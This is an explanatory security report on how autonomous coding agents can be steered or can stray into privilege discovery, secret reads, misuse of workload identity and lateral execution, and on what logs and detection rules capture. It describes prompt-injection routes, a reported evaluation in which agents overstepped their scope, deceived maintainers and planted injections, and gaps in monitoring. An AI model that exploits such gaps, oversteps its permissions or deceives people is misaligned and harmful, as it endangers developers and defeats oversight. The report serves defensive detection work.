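# Threat patterns in autonomous coding agents: privilege discovery, secret reads, workload identity misuse and lateral execution

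## What a coding agent is allowed to do, and how that can turn to misuse

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by repeatedly calling tools such as a shell, a file editor, web search and sometimes a company's cloud services. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Earlier coding assistants suggested the next line or answered questions about a function, whereas an agent reads the bug report, changes the files, runs the tests and opens a pull request (a proposed change for others to review), often with little human attention. It acts under somebody's account, usually a developer's, or under the identity of a program in the cloud, and it can do more or less whatever that account or identity can do.

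Misuse begins when the agent uses this authority for something the account's owner never wanted. It may look up the account's permissions, read passwords and keys, act under a cloud program's identity, or run code on another machine. These actions all occur in ordinary development work too, so misuse is hard to identify.

### The tool-call loop

The model itself only produces text. Around it runs a second program, the harness, which carries out actions. When the model's output contains a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, the harness performs the action and returns the result. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows one harmless job through this cycle, a request to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts:

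1. The harness sends the model the request along with descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a call to the shell tool to run the test suite. The harness runs it and returns the output, which lists three failures.
2. The model requests the source file and its test file, and the harness returns the contents of both.
3. The model requests an edit to the source file and then a second test run. All three tests pass.
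4. The model replies with text alone. With no tool call left to carry out, the loop ends.

Larger jobs chain dozens of tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's Codex, where the harness appends each tool's output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model for the next step. This matters for security because the user's request, a stranger's bug report and the contents of a web page all reach the model as parts of one long text. Items in that text carry role labels, such as "system" or "user", which indicate how much weight the model should give them, but only the model's training makes it treat them differently.

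The user also controls the agent through the harness. In Claude Code's manual mode, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the harness asks the user before each file edit or shell command. In auto mode, the default for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions, a classifier (an automatic filter) reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without asking the user. The session continues after a block. The model receives a rejection message as the tool's result, just as it would receive the output of a failing test. Anthropic notes that the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

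Codex adds a sandbox, a restricted environment for the commands it runs. Bolin points out that this sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools the user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for attaching outside services to an agent, have to enforce their own limits.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

An approval determines whether a command runs but doesn't change the account it runs under. Anthropic tells users that Claude Code has access to any command they could run themselves, from build tools to system utilities.

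Computer scientists call this kind of permission ambient authority. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user", and compares it to a building whose doors have no keys and open for anyone permitted to enter. Unix file access works this way. When a program asks to open a file, the operating system checks the account the program runs under; the program presents no credential and states no purpose. If that account has permission, the operating system treats a coding agent opening a file of passwords like any other file access.

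Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* is the classic account of what can go wrong. It tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler collected usage statistics in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write there, but the directory also held the billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions and let it overwrite the billing records.

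Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not indicate which one a given write relied on. He also insists that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when somebody widened the compiler's permissions. A team can create the same problem by giving a well-behaved agent one more credential for one more task.

A coding agent is a deputy that is much easier to confuse than the compiler. The Tymshare user could supply only a file name, whereas anyone who can put text in front of an agent can give it detailed instructions. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an object that both identifies a file and grants access to it, so that the compiler could send debugging output only to a place the user had authority over. Capabilities do not fit coding agents well, because a request like "Fix the failing tests" does not list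 the files the job will need, and the agent finds them by searching. It is easier to grant broad access at the start and rely on approvals afterwards.

### What lies within reach

On a developer's machine, broad access covers much more than the project. *The Enterprise's Highest-Risk Deployment*, by Straiker, a company that sells security for AI agents, lists SSH keys (which log in to other machines), cloud credentials, .env files (plain-text settings that often hold database passwords) and source code. Broad access can also include tokens that publish software packages, the right to push changes to shared repositories, and any internal services a logged-in employee can reach on the company network. Claude Code snapshots files before it edits them, so a user can reverse a bad edit, but Anthropic warns that actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments can't be undone this way.

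Some agents run as cloud workloads instead, for example in a container that a build pipeline starts for each proposed change. There may be no developer's home directory to read there, but the agent has a workload identity, which the platform issues to a running program. This could be a cloud role or a service account in Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. The platform typically supplies credentials for that identity to any program inside the workload, through a local network address or a token file. Environment variables often hold further secrets, and a secrets store may release more to the role. The agent may also be able to reach internal databases, which frequently accept connections from neighbouring workloads that they would refuse from outside.

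How much access this gives an agent depends on its container's role. One container can only fetch its own code, while another, with a role set up in a hurry, can administer the entire cloud account.

### Three origins of misuse

An attacker can use this authority without direct access to the machine through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a developer asks an agent to summarise recent GitHub issues. One issue contains hidden instructions to read the developer's cloud credentials, send them to an outside server and delete the repository's history. Because the agent has the developer's privileges, each step is an ordinary local action, and the tool calls look legitimate in the logs.

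That scenario is invented, but Chen and colleagues cite audits from April to September 2025 that disclosed exploitable weaknesses in eight deployed coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Attackers can plant text in a README, a code comment, a bug report or the description of an MCP tool. Because the harness loads project rules files, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, as instructions in every session, anyone who can alter one in a repository can instruct the agents of everyone who clones that repository. Straiker, which has a product to sell, reports that in its own tests 36% of successful attacks on coding agents ended with the attacker's code running on the developer's machine. The figure covers only attacks that worked, so it doesn't measure how often injection succeeds.

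In other cases the person giving the instructions is the attacker. Chen and colleagues give a second-hand account of a September 2025 spying operation in which hackers backed by the Chinese state are said to have used Claude Code, with tools attached through MCP, against about thirty targets. The agent reportedly carried out most of the steps on its own. This differs from a confused-deputy attack because the agent was following its own operator's instructions. An attacker may also pose as a legitimate operator. Straiker describes criminals who set up 88 cloned domains imitating Claude Code and five other products to install malware that steals, among other things, the keys developers use for their coding assistants. A thief with such a key can run an agent as the victim, and the activity will appear under the victim's account in the provider's records.

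In the remaining case, misuse starts without an attacker. An agent that cannot finish its task in the expected way may try another, and if it has broad permissions, some of the other ways break limits that nobody thought to write down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered this behaviour in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber evaluation in which seven models worked on two simulated networks built for practice attacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

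The conditions were unusual, and AISI sets them out:

- The evaluators had deliberately switched on internet access, so that agents could download tools.
- They had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, in order to measure what the models could do at most.
- In a number of runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that no solution existed within the intended scope.
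- Nobody had told the agents to keep away from outside systems or to refrain from deceiving people.

The agents did not break out of their virtual machines. They used a connection that the evaluators had given them.

In 43 runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These counts do not convert well into rates. AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained line of activity by one agent, and the runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left on GitHub.

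In the most serious case, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes, the agent searched GitHub for keywords from its task and chose a public software project that it had apparently mistaken for part of the exercise. It proposed a malicious code change, created a second account to vouch for the first, and emailed the maintainers under invented names. It also hid prompt injections in an issue, aimed at other people's coding agents. A human maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm. The evaluation had no monitoring of its own, and AISI staff learned of the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because general security monitoring flagged traffic leaving through the anonymity network Tor.

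The tests show that an agent can do this without an attacker's prompting, but they don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, finds the outcome entirely unsurprising given open internet access and disabled filters. The task was also an attack to begin with, so a model that looks for further ways to attack has strayed less from its instructions than one that does so while repairing a test. But impossible tasks cannot be the whole explanation, because AISI saw the behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI also leaves open whether the agents recognised that their targets were real. Either way, the maintainer had to deal with a malicious pull request.

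For an investigator, the three origins of misuse differ mainly in where the cause appears. An injected instruction appears in a tool result, while a hostile operator's instruction appears in the prompt. An agent that exceeds its scope leaves no such instruction, so the investigator has to compare what it did with what its user asked for. In all three cases, security sensors on the machine may record the same event, one program opening one file under one account.

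### Four stages, and the catalogues they cut across

Whatever its cause, the misuse covered here involves one or more of four stages. Privilege discovery means finding out which identity the agent is running under and what that identity is allowed to do. A secret read means accessing a password, key or token in a file, environment variable or secrets store. Workload identity misuse means using a running program's identity for a purpose outside that program's job. Lateral execution means causing code to run on another machine, in another workload or under another identity.

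The stages often follow no fixed order. In the example from Chen and colleagues, the attack through a planted GitHub issue starts with a secret read. The published accounts don't mention the AISI agent stealing a key before it went after strangers' machines. An agent can also find a token by accident and only then look up what it gives access to. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, has its own section because its stages can be followed one by one.

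Security teams usually sort such behaviour with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE. Each tactic in ATT&CK is an attacker's aim, such as Discovery or Lateral Movement, and the techniques grouped under it are ways of achieving that aim. According to the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business systems, and adds techniques that concern AI. MITRE also keeps ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a catalogue with the same layout for attacks on AI systems, which has an entry for prompt injection. A single episode with a coding agent may need both catalogues, ATLAS for how the attacker steered the model and ATT&CK for what the agent then did to files, accounts and machines.

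"Privilege discovery" and "lateral execution" are working labels, not categories in either catalogue. Most of privilege discovery falls under ATT&CK's Discovery tactic. MITRE's *August 2026 Enterprise Updates* (2026), for instance, lists T1069.003, the look-up of cloud permission groups, there. But Discovery also includes much that has nothing to do with privileges, and a search for rights begins to overlap with another tactic, Privilege Escalation, as soon as the agent uses what it has found. Lateral execution combines two separate ATT&CK tactics, Lateral Movement and Execution. A coding agent often does both at once, because a single tool call can reach another system and start code on it.

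ATT&CK's categories also change. Version 19 split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* notes that most technique numbers stayed the same. A detection rule that cites a technique number therefore needs less upkeep than one that cites a tactic. Both catalogues also assume an adversary. When an agent oversteps to finish its task, there is no adversary, and a technique number records what the agent did but not its intent.

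## What the logs record when an agent acts

When a coding agent runs a command, up to four kinds of system can record it. The harness keeps a log of tool calls. A security sensor on the machine collects endpoint telemetry, a record of processes, files and connections. If the command contacts a cloud provider or a Kubernetes cluster, that service adds an entry to its control-plane audit log, which records requests to its management interface. Firewalls, proxies and name servers keep network logs. No identifier appears in all four kinds of log, so an investigator tracing an action from the prompt to the cloud has to match entries by account, machine and time.

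### The tool-call log

Of the four records, only the tool-call log has fields for the user's prompt, the approval and the tool's name. Claude Code writes two versions of this log. One is a transcript file for each session, stored in the user's home directory. The other is a stream of events in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending logs, measurements and traces from programs to a central collector. The stream is off until somebody configures it. For security monitoring, companies can send it to a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from many sources and runs detection rules over them.

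The documentation for the stream, Anthropic's *Monitoring*, describes more than 25 types of event. These matter most to an investigator:

| Event | When Claude Code logs it | Main fields | Left out by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `user_prompt` | The user submits a prompt | Prompt length | Prompt text |
| `assistant_response` | The model returns text | Response length, model | Response text |
| `tool_decision` | The harness accepts or rejects a tool call | Decision, its source, tool name | Command, file path and other arguments |
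| `tool_result` | A tool finishes | Success, duration, size of input and result | Arguments, full error message |
| `permission_mode_changed` | The approval mode changes | Old mode, new mode, trigger | Nothing |
| `mcp_server_connection` | An MCP server connects, disconnects or fails | Status, connection type, where the user configured it | Server name, error message |
| `hook_execution_complete` | Hooks finish (commands that run at fixed points in a session) | Number that ran, number that blocked an action | Hook configuration |
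| `api_request` | The harness sends a request to the model | Model, token counts, cost | The conversation itself |

Every event normally has a `session.id`. A `prompt.id` marks everything that happens between one prompt and the next, and a `tool_use_id` links the decision on a tool call to its result. *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* (Niemi, April 2026) describes how the security team at Elastic, a security software company, collects these events from the company's own engineers. It lists only five event types and treats `event.sequence` as a counter that rises throughout a session. According to Anthropic's current documentation, however, the counter belongs to the running process and restarts when a user resumes an old session, so the safe way to order events is by timestamp, with the counter as a tie-breaker.

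By default, the stream includes very little content. When the agent runs a shell command, the result event records the tool's name (Bash), whether it succeeded, how long it took and how many bytes went in and came out, but not the command itself. One setting adds the full command line, file paths and other arguments, along with the names of user-connected MCP tools, which otherwise all appear as `mcp_tool`. Separate settings add the text of prompts and of the model's replies.

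Even with all of those on, the ordinary events don't include tool output, a serious gap for anyone investigating prompt injection. To capture that output centrally, a company has to turn on tracing with tool content, a beta feature, or log the full requests and responses between the harness and the model. According to Anthropic, these full logs contain the whole conversation except the model's extended thinking, which Claude Code always removes.

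More detailed logs are also riskier to keep. A command line can include a password, so a collector that stores full detail may give attackers another place to steal secrets. Anthropic advises companies to turn on full detail only if they have approved their collector to hold such data.

These events normally identify the developer, because Claude Code has no service account of its own in a session that a developer starts. If the developer has signed in with a Claude account, each event includes an email address and an account number. Events from a session that uses a plain API key, or that reaches the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, include only the session identifier and an installation identifier that Claude Code generates at random. Companies can add a user name through the configuration, and they should probably add a host name too, since the documented fields include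 neither a host name nor a process number.

Anything that runs under the developer's account can usually edit the local transcript, including the agent's own shell commands unless a sandbox prevents it. (The section on the Hugging Face intrusion discusses falsified transcripts.) Claude Code also deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. Exported events are harder to tamper with because they leave the machine every five seconds by default.

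The weak point of the export is its configuration. Administrators can fix the collector's address through managed settings, which override the developer's own, but they also have to lock the setting that controls the event stream, or a developer can switch it off. A newer event, `managed_settings_resolved`, reports which managed sources a session used, which helps a company find machines running under the wrong policy. A machine that sends no events will still go unnoticed unless somebody compares the machines reporting to the SIEM with a list of those that run the agent.

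Codex has a similar export. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent guide, lists a conversation identifier, the OpenAI account and the terminal type among the fields on every event. Codex also leaves out prompt text by default. It gives an investigator more detail in two events, according to *Codex CLI Observability* (Vaughan, 2026). The session-start event records the approval policy, the sandbox settings and the connected MCP servers, and the tool-result event includes an excerpt of the output. A planted instruction may therefore appear in Codex's ordinary log if it falls within the excerpt. Both guides date from April 2026, so a team that relies on these fields should check them against its installed version.

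### The records outside the harness

Endpoint telemetry comes from a sensor that usually runs with system-level rights. For each new process, the sensor typically records the program's name and path, arguments, process ID, account, start time and parent process. An investigator can use the parent records to rebuild the process ancestry, the chain from a script back through the shell to the harness. The sensor also records network connections and some file activity, though many products don't log every file read because there are so many. The telemetry has no field for the prompt, the approval or the tool call. An ordinary account usually can't stop the sensor or change what it has already sent. Someone with administrator rights on the machine may be able to stop it, and many developers have those rights on their own laptops.

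The cloud provider writes the control-plane audit log on its own systems. In Amazon Web Services (AWS), this log is CloudTrail. An entry records the time, the operation, the identity and often the access key behind the request, the source network address, any error, and a "user agent", the text client software uses to describe itself. The entry does not identify the process or agent session that made the request.

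These logs are also selective. By default, CloudTrail records management operations, such as creating a server, but not reads of individual stored files. Customers have to turn on that logging and pay for it. In Kubernetes, a policy determines how much the cluster records, from nothing to the full request and response, so two clusters can hold very different evidence of the same action. A process on a laptop can't edit the provider's entries, but an identity with administrative rights in the cloud account can stop log delivery or delete stored copies. AWS limits the damage by keeping a 90-day history of management operations that customers can't delete.

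Firewalls and cloud networks produce flow logs, which list the source and destination addresses, the ports, the amount of data and the time. A name server's log adds the host names that machines looked up, and a web proxy may add full web addresses if the company has set it up to decrypt traffic. Without decryption, the content of most connections stays hidden. Network logs also lack process names and agent sessions, and often user names, but they can be enough for a first alert, as with the Tor traffic in the AISI incident. Network administrators control these logs, so an agent on a developer's laptop could rarely alter them.

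### One tool call in four records

Suppose a developer asks an agent on a laptop whether a release is ready. The agent runs a Python script from the repository, and the script uses the developer's cloud credentials to ask AWS for a list of servers. The developer is entitled to do all of this. If the company has turned on command detail in Claude Code, the four records contain roughly the following:

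| Record | Line the call leaves | Session | Process | Identity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call log | `tool_result`: Bash, command line of the script, success, 2,300 ms | `session.id`, `prompt.id`, `tool_use_id` | None | Developer's email address | 14:02:09.4 (end of call) |
| Endpoint telemetry | Python starts with the script's path in its arguments, then connects to an AWS address | None | Process number, parent process | Operating-system account, host name | 14:02:07.2 (start), 14:02:08.1 (connection) |
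| Control-plane audit log | `DescribeInstances`, source address, user agent | None | None | Cloud identity, access key | 14:02:08 |
| Network log | Laptop to AWS address, port 443, bytes sent | None | None | Laptop's network address | 14:02 to 14:03 |

Claude Code logs a result when the tool finishes, so subtracting the call's 2.3-second duration from the logged time of 14:02:09.4 gives a start time of 14:02:07.1. The endpoint telemetry for that laptop shows a Python process starting a tenth of a second later, with the same script in its arguments and the harness among its ancestor processes, so this match is fairly safe. It depends on knowing which laptop belongs to which email address, and on clocks that agree.

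Niemi recommends joining the two records by time and host, and expects the result to show both the intent and the impact of an action. "Intent" is too strong a term, because the log can show what the user asked for but not why the model chose a particular step, or whether the idea came from a file it had just read.

The next match is also simple, because the sensor's connection record has the same addresses and ports as the network log, unless a gateway has rewritten them. The cloud entry is harder to match because its source address may belong to a gateway that the whole office shares, and its access key identifies the developer whether or not an agent used it. The user agent often names only a software library that the developer's other programs also use. If the developer had run the same script by hand in another terminal at the same time, AWS would have logged an identical entry. The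 process ancestry on the laptop can distinguish the two cases, but that evidence is missing in a container without a sensor.

Claude Code provides a more exact link when tracing is on. It gives each shell command an identifier for the current tool call in the `TRACEPARENT` environment variable, and programs that support the tracing standard can attach it to their own records. Most one-off scripts don't, and an ordinary cloud audit entry has no field for it. So for most actions, matching records to a tool call is still probabilistic. This also affects the detectors that link several events into a chain, which a later section covers.

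### A script counts as one tool call

In the example, the tool-call log has one line for everything the script did. That line would be the same if the script had also read a password file and sent it to a stranger. The result event has one command, one success flag and one duration for the whole script. Claude Code's tracing data gives each shell command a category, but the category is based on the first program in the command line, so it doesn't describe the script's contents either.

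Approvals are just as coarse, because a user who accepts a request to run the release check accepts whatever the script contains at that moment, and the agent may have edited the script two calls earlier. The log records that edit as a tool call, but Claude Code cuts each logged argument value at 512 characters and the whole set at about 4,000, so the entry may show that the agent changed the script but not what it wrote. An investigator would then need the file, or the local transcript if it still exists.

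The other records fill part of this gap. If the script starts other programs, the sensor logs each one as a child process. Work the script does inside the Python interpreter creates no child processes, so the only records of it are file activity and connections. The cloud audit log is much finer-grained than the tool-call log for the operations it covers, because it has an entry for each request. A single tool call that loops over every server in an account can match hundreds of audit entries.

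A detection rule that checks only tool calls works best when the agent uses the harness's own tools, one action at a time. It is much weaker when the agent writes a script and then runs it, and writing scripts is a large part of what people use coding agents for.

### Processes that start before the first prompt

Some activity around an agent involves no tool call. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) reports tests in which code from a repository ran after the user had marked the project as trusted but before they had typed anything. In Codex, a project's configuration could define a local MCP server, a program on the developer's machine, which Codex started when it opened the project. In Claude Code, project settings could affect which program ran during the harness's automatic startup checks. Neither case needed a response from the model or approval for a shell command.

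Codex already made users review each hook's definition before the hook could run, because hooks in a project's configuration can also run commands. The MCP route had no such second review. Datadog argues that a list of dangerous settings will always be incomplete, because an attacker needs only one hiding place that a reviewer has missed. It recommends opening unfamiliar repositories in a disposable environment with no sensitive credentials. Datadog has a product for this problem in preview, but readers can follow the advice without buying it.

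Attackers already use this approach. Datadog cites a campaign described by Microsoft in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects. The developers' code editors then ran tasks from those projects. Datadog also cites three malicious software packages that installed startup hooks for Claude Code.

An investigator who searches the log for tool calls finds nothing, but the harness may still leave indirect traces. Claude Code logs the hooks it has registered and the MCP servers that connect, and Codex lists connected servers in its session-start event. Claude Code's documentation describes no event for programs run by its own startup checks, so the main evidence for those is endpoint telemetry showing the harness as the parent process and a program inside the project folder as the child.

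Datadog suggests watching for harness processes that start Git, Python, Node.js or a shell from inside the project folder, especially before the first prompt. Endpoint telemetry doesn't include the time of that prompt, so a detection rule has to take it from the tool-call log. A rule that relies on one signal will also produce many false positives, because agents routinely run Git and start MCP servers for legitimate reasons. Datadog therefore recommends combining the process ancestry with the program's full path, working directory, environment and timing.

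### Sessions with no human decisions

The `source` field on a `tool_decision` event only partly shows who approved or rejected a call. The values `user_temporary` and `user_permanent` mean a person said yes at a prompt, and `user_reject` normally means a person said no. The value `config` means the harness decided automatically, but it doesn't indicate why. The reason could be a company policy, a rule in the developer's own settings, an inherently safe tool, the current approval mode, or a permission the user gave earlier in the same session.

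Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general work, also records an automatic classifier's verdict under `config`. According to Anthropic, newer versions add a separate field for the verdict, so a reader can distinguish calls the classifier reviewed from calls that only matched a setting, though no person reviewed either kind.

When a user starts a session with approval prompts switched off, every call goes through without a human decision. The log may record an accepted decision and a result for every call, yet contain no evidence that a person approved any of them. A long run of `config` values doesn't prove that prompts were off, because an ordinary session with broad allow rules can produce a similar log.

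Elastic's detection rule *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* (2026) searches endpoint telemetry for coding agents that start with command-line arguments that remove or automate approvals. It covers Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and OpenCode. Elastic rates the rule as medium severity and labels its noise level high. Many alerts will come from build pipelines or isolated test machines where somebody turned the prompts off on purpose. Elastic's guidance tells analysts to follow up an alert by checking the child processes and recent changes to the agent's configuration.

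The rule matches arguments at process start, so it doesn't cover a user who switches modes during a session. Claude Code logs that switch as `permission_mode_changed`, so a company needs both records. Both may miss a configuration file that turns prompts off from the beginning, since the arguments look normal and the mode never changes. Codex's session-start event is more useful in this case because it records the approval policy.

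## Privilege discovery: finding out what an identity may do

In privilege discovery, an agent finds out what its identity may do, either by looking up its permissions or by making requests and seeing which fail. Neither method changes anything on the system. MITRE's *Permission Groups Discovery* (2017) notes that preventive controls can't easily stop such look-ups because they rely on normal system features, so defenders mostly have to detect them.

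### Orientation, discovery and escalation

MITRE says the techniques in ATT&CK's Discovery tactic help adversaries "orient themselves before deciding how to act". That definition works for an intruder, who has no legitimate reason to look around, but a coding agent does have a legitimate reason. It often starts a session without knowing which version of Python the machine has, which branch of the repository is open or which account it is using, and it has to check.

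The task provides a workable boundary between orientation and privilege discovery. Orientation establishes a fact that the next step of the job depends on, while privilege discovery maps what the identity could do, whether or not the job calls for it. A look-up of the current account can be either, and a log entry for one such look-up isn't enough to tell which, but the breadth of the requests is a better clue.

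The difference is unusually clear in Kubernetes, which has separate requests for narrow and broad permission checks. A SelfSubjectAccessReview returns a yes or no about one action, such as creating a pod (a group of containers) in one namespace (a named division of the cluster). A SelfSubjectRulesReview returns a list of what the identity may do in a namespace. An agent that needs to create a pod has an obvious use for the first but seldom needs the second. AWS has a similar pair of requests: `GetCallerIdentity` returns the current account and identity, while `ListAttachedRolePolicies` returns the policies that give a role its permissions.

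MITRE defines privilege escalation as gaining higher-level permissions. An agent that reads its role's policies is performing discovery, which becomes escalation if it then attaches a more permissive policy to the role. Audit logs separate the two fairly well because reading a policy and attaching one are different operations. An agent can also do harm without escalating. If it learns that its role may open a secrets store and then opens it, the result is a secret read made with a permission it already had.

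### Two hard cases

Suppose a developer asks an agent to deploy a new version to the company's test account, and the agent first requests its own cloud identity. The response includes the account number, which lets the agent confirm that it is about to change the test account and not the production one. A careful engineer would do the same. This check is orientation, because the agent would stop the job if the account number were wrong. Checking the one permission that the deployment needs would also be orientation. But if the agent went on to list every role in the account, it would be requesting information that the deployment doesn't require.

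A developer asks an agent to restart a stalled service in a Kubernetes cluster, the cluster denies the agent's request, and the agent then lists every permission it has. The agent may be diagnosing the problem so it can tell the developer what is missing, or it may be looking for another way to restart the service. The Kubernetes error message normally includes the missing permission, so the full list adds little to a diagnosis, and requesting it counts as privilege discovery.

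Listing an identity's permissions isn't necessarily misuse. If the agent reports the missing permission and stops, it has only checked more than it needed to. But if it finds that it may run commands inside another workload and restarts the service from there, it has worked around a limit that somebody set. This can happen without an attacker, because a model may try a different approach when the cluster refuses a request, as it does when the harness blocks one. An investigator therefore has to read the agent's next few actions before judging whether the listing was part of misuse.

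### Where each form appears

| Form | Best record | Sign in that record | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the local user and groups | Endpoint telemetry | One of the system's account tools starts, with the harness among its ancestor processes | Why the agent or its script ran the tool |
| Request for the caller's cloud identity | Cloud audit log | `GetCallerIdentity` in AWS | Whether the agent or its user made the request |
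| Listing of a role's policies | Cloud audit log | `ListRolePolicies` or `ListAttachedRolePolicies` in AWS | Whether the agent or its user made the request |
| Review of one's own Kubernetes permissions | Kubernetes audit log | `selfsubjectaccessreviews` or `selfsubjectrulesreviews` as the resource | Which permission the caller checked, unless the cluster logs request bodies |
| Burst of refused requests | Kubernetes or cloud audit log | A "forbid" decision in Kubernetes, an access-denied error in AWS | Whether the caller was probing or somebody had set its permissions wrongly |

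The tool-call log can also show all of these if command detail is on and the agent doesn't bundle its requests into a script.

Local checks are the weakest signal because they are routine on a developer's machine, where installers and build scripts often check whether they are running with administrator rights. According to the detection notes in MITRE's entry, local group checks on Linux often precede privilege escalation or a move to another machine over SSH. Those later events deserve more attention than the check.

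Endpoint telemetry also covers some Kubernetes discovery. Elastic's rule *Kubectl Workload and Cluster Discovery* matches process events in which kubectl, the standard Kubernetes command-line client, starts with arguments that list namespaces, nodes or other parts of a cluster. Elastic rates the rule low-severity and classes it as a building block, which means its alerts mainly serve as input to other rules. The rule is most useful on machines where nobody is supposed to use kubectl, so it is less suited to many developers' laptops.

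### What the published rules compare

Most published rules for this stage depend on a baseline, a record of what an identity or a piece of software has done recently. Elastic's *AWS STS GetCallerIdentity API Called for the First Time* (2024) alerts when an identity successfully requests its own details for the first time in ten days. This request needs no permissions, so anyone with a stolen key can use it to check whether the key works and whose it is.

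Elastic justifies the rule by saying that a legitimate user should already know which account they are using. That is a reasonable assumption about a person, but many coding agents have to look the account up. The rule's window is also only ten days, so a user whose agent makes the call only when it deploys, once a fortnight, will trigger the rule every time.

Still, the rule may produce fewer alerts than this suggests. In a tuning note, Elastic reported no troubling alerts in its telemetry. One likely reason is that the rule excludes assumed roles, which are temporary identities that people and programs take on. It excludes them because looking up one's identity after assuming a role is common. Developers who sign in to AWS through their company's single sign-on usually work under such roles, so the rule doesn't cover their agents either.

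Elastic's *AWS EC2 Role GetCallerIdentity from New Source AS Organization* (2026) fills part of this gap. It alerts when a virtual server's role makes the identity call from a network operator that the role hasn't used for that call in the past ten days, but it ignores Amazon's and Google's networks. The rule should therefore detect a thief who tests a server's stolen credentials elsewhere. An agent that oversteps on the server itself will usually cause no alert, because it connects through Amazon's network. Neither rule covers a container role whose session name doesn't contain a server's identifier.

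For Kubernetes, Elastic's *Kubernetes Suspicious Self-Subject Review via Unusual User Agent* alerts when a service account or a node (one of the cluster's machines) reviews its own permissions through unusual client software. People reviewing their own permissions don't trigger it. Elastic calls the behaviour highly unusual for non-human identities, but it has lowered the rule's severity from medium to low and added the client condition. The earlier version, *Kubernetes Suspicious Self-Subject Review*, fired on every review by a service account or node. Neither version distinguishes the narrow yes-or-no review from the full list, but an analyst can tell them apart by the resource name in the audit log.

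Google Cloud treats a similar event as more serious. When a service account's credentials are used to investigate that account's own roles and permissions, its Security Command Center reports "Service Account Self-Investigation" and tells the customer to take immediate action. Google Cloud also has a finding specific to AI agents, which reports an unauthorised call from an agent's identity into another project and has low severity by default.

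Elastic's rule *Kubernetes Forbidden Request from Unusual User Agent* (2025) fires when the cluster refuses a request from a client whose user agent hasn't appeared among refused requests in the previous seven days. The user agent is only the software's description of itself, so the rule is better at detecting unfamiliar software than at identifying who is using it.

Amazon's detector, GuardDuty, includes a Kubernetes finding called `PermissionChecked`, which AWS's *EKS Protection finding types* lists under anomalous discovery. GuardDuty learns what is normal from features such as the container's configuration, the request's source network and the user agent, according to AWS (2023). AWS's *KubernetesPermissionCheckedDetails* shows that the finding can record which resource and action the caller checked and whether the caller had permission. An analyst can then see whether the check was related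 to the workload's job.

Other rules use fixed thresholds and need no history for each identity:

- Elastic's *Kubernetes Multi-Resource Discovery* counts the kinds of resource that one client reads or lists within a minute, out of nine that describe the cluster's layout and permissions. Three kinds are enough for an alert. Refused requests count too, because they still show what the caller tried to reach.
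- Elastic's *Kubernetes Potential Endpoint Permission Enumeration Attempt Detected* matches a mixture of allowed and refused requests from one identity and address. It requires more than five different request addresses, more than three kinds of resource and fewer than 75 requests in total.
- Elastic's *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource* (2024) alerts on more than five different read-only operations by one identity within ten seconds, but only if they come from Amazon's command-line client.

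The thresholds fit scripts better than they fit an agent working step by step. An agent that waits for the model between tool calls will rarely make six different AWS requests in ten seconds, though it may well read three kinds of Kubernetes resource in a minute. If it writes a Python script, as in the earlier release-check example, the requests may come fast enough, but they carry the user agent of a Python library, which the AWS rule excludes. Elastic's *GKE Multi-Resource Discovery*, the version for Google's Kubernetes service, is stricter in another way because it requires the burst to include requests about both layout and permissions. This should avoid flagging some programs that only take an inventory.

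These rules can flag the harmless one of the two hard cases and miss the other. The check before a deployment can trigger the AWS identity rule if the agent uses a long-lived key and hasn't made the call for ten days. Listing all permissions after a refusal produces only one refused request and one review, too few to trigger any of the burst rules. It triggers the other Kubernetes rules only if the client is unfamiliar, and the self-review rule also requires the agent to run under a service account or node identity.

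### Why a new agent looks abnormal

A newly deployed agent may have a new identity, client and network address, and everything it does is a first occurrence. Its permissions are often incomplete, so some of its requests are refused. Elastic's guidance for the permission-enumeration rule describes the same problem with ordinary software, where a new component tests several resources during startup and is refused access because nobody has finished granting its permissions. Elastic's *Kubernetes Unusual Decision by User Agent* also warns that new deployments can temporarily introduce unfamiliar user agents.

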